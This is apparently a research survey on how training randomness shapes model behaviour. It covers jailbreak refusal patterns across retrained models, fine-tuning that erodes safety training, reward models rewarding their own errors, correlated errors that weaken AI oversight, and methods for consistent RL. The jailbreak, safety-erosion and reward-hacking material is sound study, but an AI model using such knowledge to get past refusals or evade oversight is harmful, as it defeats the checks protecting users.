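Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, a small change in the training procedure can produce a model that generalises very differently, whereas similar runs with low path dependence produce models that behave in much the same way, whatever they learned first.

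Suppose a company has trained an aligned model. If path dependence is low, the next run will probably produce an aligned model too, and so will a run at another company that uses roughly the same method. A bad result would recur just as reliably, however many new seeds the company tried. If path dependence is high, the next run might turn out differently, and another company would have to copy the procedure very precisely to get the same result. Hebbar and Hubinger mention that it might help if a careless copy also damaged the model's capabilities, because its developers would then notice.

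High path dependence has an advantage, though. Properties a model acquires early would tend to last, so developers could inspect it halfway through training, while it is still fairly simple, and rely on what they found. With low path dependence, the network could reorganise late in training and make such a check useless.

Developers might predict a finished model's behaviour from an earlier run or from an earlier stage of the same run. Treating path dependence as a single scale assumes that when one of these predicts well, the other predicts poorly. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether that is true, and Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, allows that both could predict well at once.

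Hubinger saw evidence on each side and leaned slightly towards low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised alike and sometimes completely differently. But some networks that learn arithmetic use poor solutions for a long time before learning the right algorithm, as if the early stages hadn't mattered. Arithmetic has only one right answer, though, whereas the maze agents had several equally good ways to find a yellow line, and which one they learned depended on their seed.

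One reader replied to Hebbar and Hubinger that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers might be able to choose how much of it they want. The reader added that it is hard to show that a process has little path dependence, because that requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input. Even if training with ten different seeds produces models that behave alike, we can't conclude that a slightly different procedure would produce the same behaviour, which Hebbar and Hubinger list as a separate question.

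### Refusals in 150 models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much each kind of retraining changes what a model refuses. They began with 75 language models of one billion weights, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 data "recipes" with three different seeds per recipe. Each recipe is a body of text with its own filtering and mixing. They then gave every model the same post-training, including safety training, under two seeds, which produced 150 models.

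They then sampled 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, all written to get past a model's safeguards, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The resulting list of 3,212 rates is the model's refusal pattern, and the correlation between two lists measures how alike the models are. With only 20 replies per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the researchers corrected for sampling noise:

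$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here r_ab is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρ_a estimates the correlation between a's rates and those from a second test of a. If two identical models each had a ρ of 0.95, their measured correlation would be about 0.95 and their corrected correlation would be 1.

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | Its square |
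|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 97% |
| Pretraining run, same data | 0.811 | 66% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 61% |

The squared correlation is the share of the prompt-to-prompt variation in one model's rates that a straight-line prediction from the other model would explain. Any of the other models explains about 61%, because some prompts are harder than others for all of them. Another run on the same data raises this only to 66%. A model built on the same pretrained network improves the prediction much more. The three kinds of model ranked in this order in all 25 recipes.

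The shared difficulty of the prompts makes separate runs look more alike. On one subset of prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated and removed the effects of features that recur across many prompts. The gap between repeating only the post-training and repeating the pretraining then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

They also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice on their own hardware, with the original seed, code, data and starting weights. The seed did not fix the refusal pattern, since models from the three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average rather than almost perfectly. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 with a new seed and 0.985 when only the post-training seed changed. Even the two reruns, which used the same kind of hardware and software, correlated at only 0.851. Sharing just the initial weights, or just the order of the data, made no detectable difference.

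Chang and colleagues repeated only one of the 75 runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But reusing the seed seems to preserve very little of the refusal pattern unless the arithmetic is also identical throughout. A company that lost a model's weights could not expect to recover the model's refusals by rerunning the old training script.

The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. Given a model from one post-training seed, the researchers could always pick out the model with the same pretraining from among all 75 runs. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they could do this 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a new run was much harder, and they succeeded for 24 of 50 models.

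### What the overall refusal rate adds

The data seem to matter more for how often a model refuses than for which prompts it refuses. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in the models' overall refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70% for the data and 16% to 59% for the run, so the run could matter more than the data.

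Even for overall rates, a single model is a poor guide to the effect of its training data. Comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the order found with the full set of models 23.4% of the time. The typical error with one model was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points.

A model's weaknesses carry over to a retrained model more reliably as a group than individually. On the 10% of prompts that one model refused least often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed to refuse only about 7% less often. But when one model failed to refuse a particular prompt at least nine times in ten, a model with the same pretraining and a new post-training seed did the same only 75% of the time, and a model from a new pretraining run did so 61% of the time. A list of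 known failures is therefore a reasonable warning about the next model, but it doesn't reliably show which prompts that model will fail to refuse.

The 0.984 comes from repeating post-training with very little changed. The seed affected only the order of the examples, and there was no reinforcement learning, in which each model would have generated its own training data. A company that revised its post-training could see much larger changes. Small differences in pretraining can also affect behaviour. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their text and still refused differently after identical post-training.

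The automatic judge that labelled the replies also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at about 53%, but an audit lowered that estimate to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies themselves, models with the same pretraining still agreed with each other more than the others did. The gap in uncorrected correlation was 0.156, though the interval ran from 0.036 to 0.294. Replacing the safety data with a different public dataset barely changed the gap.

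### Fine-tuning, and the models that supply the reward

Many companies fine-tune a finished model rather than pretrain their own. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably this happens. They fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

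Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the same model trained for four passes on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference comes from randomness in the replies, since one model can also score differently on repeated tests.

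The direction of the change may be consistent because its main cause is the data. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers from the original model, fine-tuning did much less damage. Someone planning a similar fine-tune could therefore predict that safety will probably get worse, but would have to test the finished model to learn by how much.

Retraining can also change the reward. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices to score answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest models, for example, picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with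 a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The researchers then had a language model write 16 answers and let each reward model choose the best. On two tasks, and at every size, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Several answers being about equally good could explain this disagreement, but not why reward models from other pretraining seeds gave the chosen answers clearly lower scores than the reward model that chose them. Part of what that model rewarded was therefore its own error. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more. Agreement fell further when a language model was trained against one of the reward models, particularly when the language model was only loosely held to its original behaviour.

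All the reward models also made some of the same mistakes. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, even when the researchers combined five reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later explained mathematically that combining reward models removes their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. A company that retrains its reward model should expect the shared errors to return and the others to be replaced by new ones.

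### Partners that fail together

Two agents can each do well and still fail when they have to work together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Players who train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. If someone retrains one of them with a different partner, it may settle on any of the nine, so the old and new players match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Both would have done better with the tenth lever, which training together never favours.

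Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained with one method scored 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

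Some of those agents also had different network designs, but changing the seed alone is enough. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents that differed only in their seed. In two-player games, the score fell from 24.51 when agents played with copies of themselves to 15.45 when they played with agents from other runs. In four-player games, it fell from 24.59 with copies to 0.31 when each player came from a different run.

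Methods for avoiding this have improved a great deal. Hu and colleagues trained agents with partners that used randomly relabelled colours, so that no convention could depend on a particular colour. Combined with another change, this raised the score to 22.07 when agents from different runs played together. The method was less effective with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained this way scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 with agents from other runs. Forkel and colleagues then almost eliminated the gap for two players by giving a standard algorithm a much larger bonus for varied actions during training. Their agents scored 24.48 with copies and 24.45 with agents from other runs.

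Agents that can play with agents from every other run of their own method may still be bad partners for anyone else. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of two-player Hanabi agents with outside partners. These partners included bots trained on records of human games and a hand-written bot that follows human players' conventions.

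| Agent | With a copy | With another run | With bots trained on human games | With the hand-written bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, small bonus for variety | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Standard training, large bonus for variety | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 with the human conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained to favour the moves of a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

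The second agent matches almost perfectly across seeds and does badly with both kinds of outside partner. Runs of one method can agree because they all learn the same unusual convention. When a company replaces one part of a larger system, the relevant test is therefore to pair the new model with its actual partners, including people, and comparing it with other runs of the same training can't substitute for that.

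Language models wrote the programs in the last two rows by drafting code to play the game, testing it and revising it. Such programs also did well in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, agents from standard self-play averaged 172 points with their training partners and 36 with agents from other runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 and 196, although each run began with a differently worded prompt and had no access to the others. Programs by models from different companies also worked well together.

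Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from pretraining may help the programs coordinate. Memory of the game is unlikely to explain all of the coordination, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and still wrote programs that beat every earlier method. But repeated runs of one language model are not independent as networks trained from scratch are, because every run starts with the same learned assumptions about what a sensible partner would do.

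### Are language models becoming more alike?

One general reason to expect pretraining runs to converge is that a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and only one set of probabilities is exactly right. If every run learned those probabilities perfectly, all the models would make identical predictions on that kind of text, whereas many different conventions can produce a perfect score in Hanabi.

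In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models trained from five random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured the average KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions. For about the first 16 training steps, all the models gave every token a similar probability. By step 256 they had become much more alike, because each had learned how common the different tokens are and little else. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, they slowly grew more alike again.

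The models' predictions improved throughout, so two runs can both become more accurate while growing less similar. This also makes early checks less reliable, since someone who compared two seeds at step 256 would have greatly overestimated how similar they would be shortly afterwards.

The larger models became similar again faster, and the smallest hardly did so at all. Models trained from different seeds came to make similar predictions for common tokens and grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than before it began. Training does little to determine behaviour in rare cases, whether rare tokens or cells that an agent seldom enters. Refusals of unusual prompts may vary between runs for the same reason, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not study refusal.

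Finished models from different companies also often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capabilities improved, especially among models trained to follow instructions.

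Part of this may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and the benchmark will count it as a shared error. Such cases make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Some models may also be related in ways that their makers have not announced. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

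Shared errors can distort a comparison between an old model and its replacement. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grader had made a mistake. A company that used its old model to grade the new one could therefore miss both a decline and an improvement.

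For open-ended questions, the similarity depends on the measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 properties of their answers, using the score

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

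D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same question, D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same question, and D_random is the average distance between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. N = 1 means that another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model. For overall meaning, D_inter was 0.176, D_intra was 0.101 and D_random was 0.895, which gives an N of about 0.91. For the way answers open, N was only 0.115, so the models' answers were similar in meaning, but each model tended to open them in its own way.

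Studies disagree about whether different models are becoming more alike over time. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. On most of the properties that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike (17 of 22) and answers from different models became less alike (14 of 21). They cite Patel and colleagues, who measured only overall meaning and found that models from 2023 to 2026 were becoming more alike. Both could be right, since models might be growing more similar in what they say but less similar in style.

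### What a new run is likely to keep

Training pushes every run towards a higher measured score, so that score is usually the easiest property to predict. *MLToolBench* (2026) describes training agents for machine-learning work by running the same reinforcement learning three times from one starting model. With a standard reward, the agents from the three runs succeeded on 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of familiar tasks, and their success rates on unfamiliar tasks were also within two percentage points of each other.

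Behaviour that the reward doesn't determine is less predictable. In *Why2Speak*, the effect that changed sign between seeds ranged from −0.070 to +0.110. The strategy behind a score can change too. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when simulated robots learned to put a peg in a hole, some seeds produced a policy that drops the peg above the hole and grasps it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on a real robot, where timing and grip are less exact. How well a policy coped with random disturbances to its actions in simulation was a good predictor of whether it would work on a real robot.

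Where alignment falls between these extremes depends on how directly training tests for it. Safety training rewards refusing harmful requests across thousands of examples, so a general tendency to refuse them should recur fairly well. A rare failure that no example covers resembles the rare tokens and unusual prompts on which runs differ most. Motives are harder to place. If pretraining made one motive much easier to learn than the others, most runs might end up with it, but nobody has trained a large model enough times to find out.

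### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models because repeated pretraining is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite one study that pretrained ten models with seven billion weights each. Each model took about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Small models are most useful when a result stays the same across several sizes. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison with models of 150 million and 300 million weights. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.204 and 0.211, compared with 0.171 for the same data recipe at one billion. The drop is a little smaller in the largest models, but three sizes of one recipe are too few to establish a trend. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, the disagreement between pretraining seeds persisted from 220 million to three billion weights, but Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models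 did become more alike. Fehlauer and colleagues' measure covers ordinary text, where there is one best prediction, while the other two studies' measures cover unusual prompts and answers that a language model has selected for their high scores.

More capable models won't necessarily behave more alike, since much depends on their goal. Chirra and colleagues asked language models of varying ability to write a program for Overcooked V2 that would either score as well as possible with a copy of itself or work with partners it had never met. When the goal was to score well with a copy, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and their scores with programs from other runs, because those models were better at exploiting private conventions. When the goal was to work with new partners, more capable models wrote programs that worked better with those from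 other runs.

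## Can training be made to give the same behaviour each time, and should it?

A developer can repeat a training run exactly by fixing the seed, the software and the hardware, but this only reproduces one arbitrary result. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents in a robot simulator, reports that learning curves for a hovering task coincided across five runs with the same seed but spread widely across five runs with different seeds. Once the developer changes the reward or the data, the old run can't be used to predict how the new agent will behave. A training method would be more useful if it made agents from separate runs behave alike.

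Such a method would make it easier to choose a reward, for example. *Why2Speak* compares two reward objectives with three seeds each, and the measured effect averages 0.029 for the first and 0.084 for the second. But when one run of each is paired, the first objective comes out ahead in two of the nine possible pairs and ties in one. A developer who trained only one agent with each reward could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

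### A temperature that depends on disagreement

The method that Hussing and colleagues propose starts from the agent's action values, Q(s, a). The agent chooses by the same Boltzmann rule that describes imperfect choice in inverse reinforcement learning, with 1/α in place of β:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

The number α is the temperature. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the action it values most, and at a high one it chooses almost evenly among all its actions. A high temperature therefore makes separate runs more alike, because it pulls them all towards the same policy of picking actions at random, regardless of their values.

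Suppose there are two actions. One run values them at 1 and 0, and another run values them at 0 and 1.

| Temperature | Chance that a run takes its own favourite | KL divergence between the runs | Chance that both take the same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 62% | 0.12 | 47% |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 nearly eliminates the divergence between the runs' policies, but the runs still take different actions about half the time, just as two agents that each toss a fair coin have identical policies but often act differently. The higher temperature also lowers the reward per choice from 1 to 0.62, by each run's own estimates.

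Hussing and colleagues therefore raise the temperature only where runs disagree. Let Δ(s) be the largest difference between the two runs' values for any action in state s. They prove that if both runs use the temperature

$$\alpha(s) = \max\left\{\alpha_{\min},\ \frac{\Delta(s)}{\kappa}\right\}$$

then the KL divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ. The two runs can give an action different probabilities for two reasons: they value that action differently, or the sums in the denominator differ. Each reason changes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities by at most Δ/α, which is never more than κ. In the example Δ is 1, so κ = 0.5 gives a temperature of 2 and guarantees a divergence of no more than 1. The true figure of 0.12 is well inside the bound.

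The temperature can fall as the runs learn. In an idealised version, where both runs share a temperature and update their values with exact knowledge of the environment, each update multiplies their disagreement by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a disagreement of 1 falls to about 0.005 or less after 50 updates. The temperature then settles at its minimum, and the policies end up close to the best one.

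In cell A of the nine-cell grid, where going right and going down are equally good, opposite errors of 0.0001 in the estimated values sent one agent right and another down. With a softmax temperature of 0.01, the first agent goes right 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. Their policies are now nearly identical because both agents choose almost evenly at random, so neither has a fixed route.

### Two estimates within one run

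In practice, one run has no access to another run's values. But many algorithms already train two networks, called critics, to estimate action values from the same data. Hussing and colleagues' method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses the difference between the critics as a stand-in for the difference between runs.

In each state, QED samples eight actions from the current policy and finds how far apart the critics are on each. It condenses the eight differences into one number, Δ̃, which gives more weight to the larger ones. Searching all possible actions for the largest difference would tend to pick out actions the agent has never tried, where both critics are guessing. The temperature is then

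$$\alpha(s) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\tilde{\Delta}(s)}{k\,d},\ \alpha_{\min},\ \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Here d is the number of dimensions of an action, such as the number of joints to move, and "clip" keeps the result between the two limits. The designer chooses k, and a smaller k requires more consistency.

Across 18 tasks, the critics' disagreement early in training accounted for 77% of the variation in how much different seeds disagreed about values. This shows that critics tend to disagree more on tasks where runs disagree more, but not that they disagree in the same states within a task. The two critics also learn from the same experience, so they may agree on a value that a run with different experience would estimate differently.

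High temperatures can also damage learning. Hussing and colleagues built a one-state example with two equally rewarded peaks, one on each side of zero, and gave the agent data from around only one. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent found that peak. At 0.15, its policy spread over a much wider range of actions, including many that its data didn't cover. The critics overestimated the value of those actions, and the agent drifted away from both peaks. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore chose two algorithms that protect against this kind of error. One is a stabilised version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, and the other is MAD-SAC, which also trains on data generated by a learned model of the environment.

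### Results on 18 control tasks

The tasks involved simulated bodies that balance, reach, swim, walk or run, and ten agents were trained on each task with each method, using different seeds. Agents from ordinary training earned high returns but diverged very widely between runs. On the cheetah running task, one agent started with a small hop, another started by walking, and a third made a medium-sized hop before a larger jump. With QED, all three agents shown began with the same wide jump.

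QED cut the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 for both SAC and MAD-SAC, and with a well-chosen k the agents lost no return. At the strictest settings, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC lost more than 10%. Using a fixed high temperature also made the runs alike, but at the lowest divergence the average return was about 7% lower than with QED.

Divergence can fall without the agents moving more alike. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, making both ten times wider cuts the KL divergence a hundredfold, even if their centres don't move. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the agents' actions over 100 steps. It fell substantially too, so at least part of the improvement is a real change in behaviour.

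The spread in returns across MAD-SAC's runs shrank by up to half. SAC did not benefit in this way, because its losses came from individual runs that failed to learn. On a one-legged hopping task where results usually vary widely, all ten MAD-SAC runs reached the same performance at k = 0.2.

QED has drawbacks that the averages partly hide. It slows learning because the agent keeps exploring until the critics agree, which can take a long time. Hussing and colleagues found that a divergence of about 1 is an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps, and the divergence often stayed above it for bodies with many joints. They tested only simulated control tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether QED would work for a language model.

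### Guaranteeing an identical policy

Replicable reinforcement learning sets a stricter standard, which is that two runs should usually return exactly the same policy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* adapts a definition from learning theory. Let r be the random numbers that the algorithm itself uses, and let S₁ and S₂ be two independent sets of experience from the same environment. The algorithm 𝒜 is ρ-replicable if

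$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{A}(S_1; r) \neq \mathcal{A}(S_2; r)\big] \le \rho$$

The runs share the random seed r but not their experience. When the environment is random, an ordinary algorithm with a fixed seed can still produce different behaviour, because slightly different experience can change a close decision. A replicable algorithm removes small differences by rounding.

Suppose both runs on the grid round their value estimates to multiples of 0.01, shifted by the same random amount. The estimates for cell A all lie between 0.7289 and 0.7291, so the chance that a rounding boundary falls between them is 0.0002 ÷ 0.01, or 2%. Otherwise they all round to the same number, and a fixed tie-breaking rule sends both agents the same way. The shift has to be random because the true value might lie on a fixed boundary, where even tiny errors would often make the runs round differently. Rounding also erases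 some real differences in value, so the resulting policy is guaranteed only to be near-optimal.

The 2023 algorithms apply to environments with few enough states and actions to list, and the one that must explore for itself needs an enormous amount of data. Doubling the number of states multiplies the data its proof requires by up to 128. In *From Generative to Episodic*, Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced that factor to 4 for tasks with few steps, compared with 2 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and proved that some extra data is unavoidable when states greatly outnumber actions. In both algorithms, halving the permitted chance of a mismatch roughly quadruples the data needed. In experiments on a small gridworld, however, the 2023 method that samples every state directly needed several orders of magnitude less data than its proof requires.

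*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* extends the guarantee to environments with too many states to list, provided that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Neural networks learn their own features, so the guarantee does not cover them. The researchers still tried rounding the action values of networks trained on two Atari games, with 15 seeds. Agreement between the agents rose in both games, partly because many of the actions have almost the same value. But on Breakout, rounding alone gave low returns because the agents agreed on the wrong actions. Adding regularisation, which constrains the network during training, restored the returns without losing the agreement.

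Another limitation is the reliance on shared random numbers. A company can reuse its own, but one that draws new numbers may get a different policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, note that a replicable algorithm could still produce exponentially many policies across all seeds. Their algorithm nearly always returns a policy from a fixed list, whatever the seed. The list's length grows roughly with the square of the number of states, while the number of possible policies grows exponentially.

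The planner ranks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose value is close enough to the best. If "down" ranks before "right", every run that estimates the values well goes down first on the grid.

Even this method can't always shorten the list to one policy. If a task changes gradually from one where action A is clearly better to one where action B is, the algorithm must switch somewhere in between. Near that point, noisy data will sometimes lead it to choose A and sometimes B.

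### Specifying the behaviour directly

A developer who cares about one behaviour may not need the whole policy to match across training runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* describes retraining a small language model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, with a reward only for correct solutions. Depending on the run, the models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures.

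The same researchers tested a phrase that didn't affect success, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples included the phrase without a rule for when to use it, the retrained models used it anywhere from never to 90% of the time. The researchers then ended every prompt with one of two markers and trained the model to use the phrase after only one of them. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly halfway through reinforcement learning, and 19 did at the end. The phrase was the same in both experiments, so the inconsistency came from the missing rule.

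A penalty for drifting from the starting policy on answers that are wrong but correctly formatted substantially narrowed the spread between runs in how often the model admitted failure. It reduced puzzle-solving in the small models and slightly improved it in a larger one. But such a penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, good or bad. The starting model admitted about 68% of its failures, so a model that copied it exactly would leave almost a third unacknowledged.

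### Keeping several solutions

Variety can be useful when conditions change. If someone adds a pit to cell H of the grid, an agent that has learned only the route through H fails, while an agent that has also learned the route through F can switch. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains agents to have such alternatives. The agent receives a label z at the start of each episode and learns a different behaviour for each label. It earns a bonus when an observer could guess the label from the states it visits, but only if its return is close to the best known. Without that condition, the agent could earn the bonus for behaviours that are easy to tell apart but do the task badly.

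After a change, the agent tries each behaviour once and keeps the one that scores best. The table shows five behaviours of a simulated cheetah when a force disturbs one of its joints. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Behaviour | No force (training) | Force 300 | Force 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −86.3 | −222.7 | −868.9 |
| 2 | −87.2 | −357.0 | −528.3 |
| 3 | −133.1 | −397.9 | −283.7 |
| 4 | −77.0 | −1238.7 | −1196.3 |
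| 5 | −72.3 | −424.1 | −669.5 |

Someone who kept only the behaviour that did best in training would have kept the fifth, which ranked fourth at a force of 300. The third behaviour did worst in training but best at a force of 500. Across three kinds of body, agents with several distinct behaviours generally coped better with obstacles, forces and motor failures than agents with one. All the methods failed when the disturbance was large enough. The agent also needs a few safe attempts in the new conditions, which a surgical robot or a self-driving car may not get.

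GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that variety is the rational response when the designer is unsure of the reward. Suppose the right answer may be A or B, with equal odds. Their method draws several answers from the policy and scores the best of them under each possible reward. If the policy gives A with probability p and the method draws two answers, the expected score is

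$$1 - \frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2}$$

Under the new objective, a policy that always answers A scores 0.5, and one that gives each answer half the time scores the maximum of 0.75. With an ordinary reward of 1 for either answer, every mixture would score the same. Because the new objective has a single best policy, separate runs should in principle converge on it and give equally varied answers. GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test whether they do, but the theorem shows that an agent can vary its answers even if every run produces the same policy.

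In one experiment, eight automatic judges rewarded a language model's answers to mathematics problems, and only some of the judges had the correct answer. Models trained this way were less affected by the faulty judges than models trained on the average reward. They were also more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts at a new problem.

That measure suits a user who can check several answers and pick one, but it is less suitable for an agent that acts only once. If A has an 80% chance of being right and B has a 20% chance, the best policy for two draws gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. A single draw from that policy is right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), whereas always answering A is right 80% of the time.

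### Disagreement as a warning

Differences between runs also show a developer what the training did not determine. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave their 100 maze agents a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, some went for the line and others for the gem, a sign that the reward had not fixed which to pursue. A developer could run several agents together and ask a person to decide whenever the agents disagree. Gross and colleagues resolved disagreements among taxi policies automatically by majority vote, but with this method the developer gets no warning when most of the policies are wrong.

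A small group of agents will miss rare differences. For example, ten seeds would probably not have produced an agent like Agent-439. Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than disagreement, since the 100 maze agents mostly behaved the same way when the line was red instead of green.

Training for consistency weakens this warning because it makes runs agree without adding any information about what the designer wants. Hussing and colleagues leave open the question of when to keep diversity. A developer could train the released system with QED and keep a few ordinary runs for comparison, but this would lose some of the savings from needing fewer runs.

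### Would consistent agents be safer?

A consistent training method can produce the same bad policy every time. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents consistently ignored the coin across seeds, so better agreement between runs would not have helped. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that a mismatch between the reward and what people want limits how predictable their agents are.

Consistency changes how failures are distributed. Suppose a training method produces a dangerous agent 10% of the time, and ten organisations each use it to train an agent. If the runs are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one agent is dangerous and almost no chance that all ten are. If every run gives the same result, both chances are 10%. The expected number of dangerous agents is one in either case. Consistency is safer when a single bad agent could cause a catastrophe, but variety is safer when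 the agents check each other's work, because then a disaster requires many of them to fail together.

Consistency would also make testing more efficient, since a fault found in one agent would probably exist in the others. But this works only in states where the agents behave the same way, and Hussing and colleagues' measure covers only the states that trained agents visit. High temperatures during training might make agents more alike in other states, because the agents explore more widely, but the experiments didn't measure this.

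The replicable algorithms do better here because their guarantee covers the policy in every state. But Hopkins and colleagues reduce the data needed partly by ignoring states that an agent would hardly ever reach. In those states, agents from two runs may take the same action without either having learned whether it is good.
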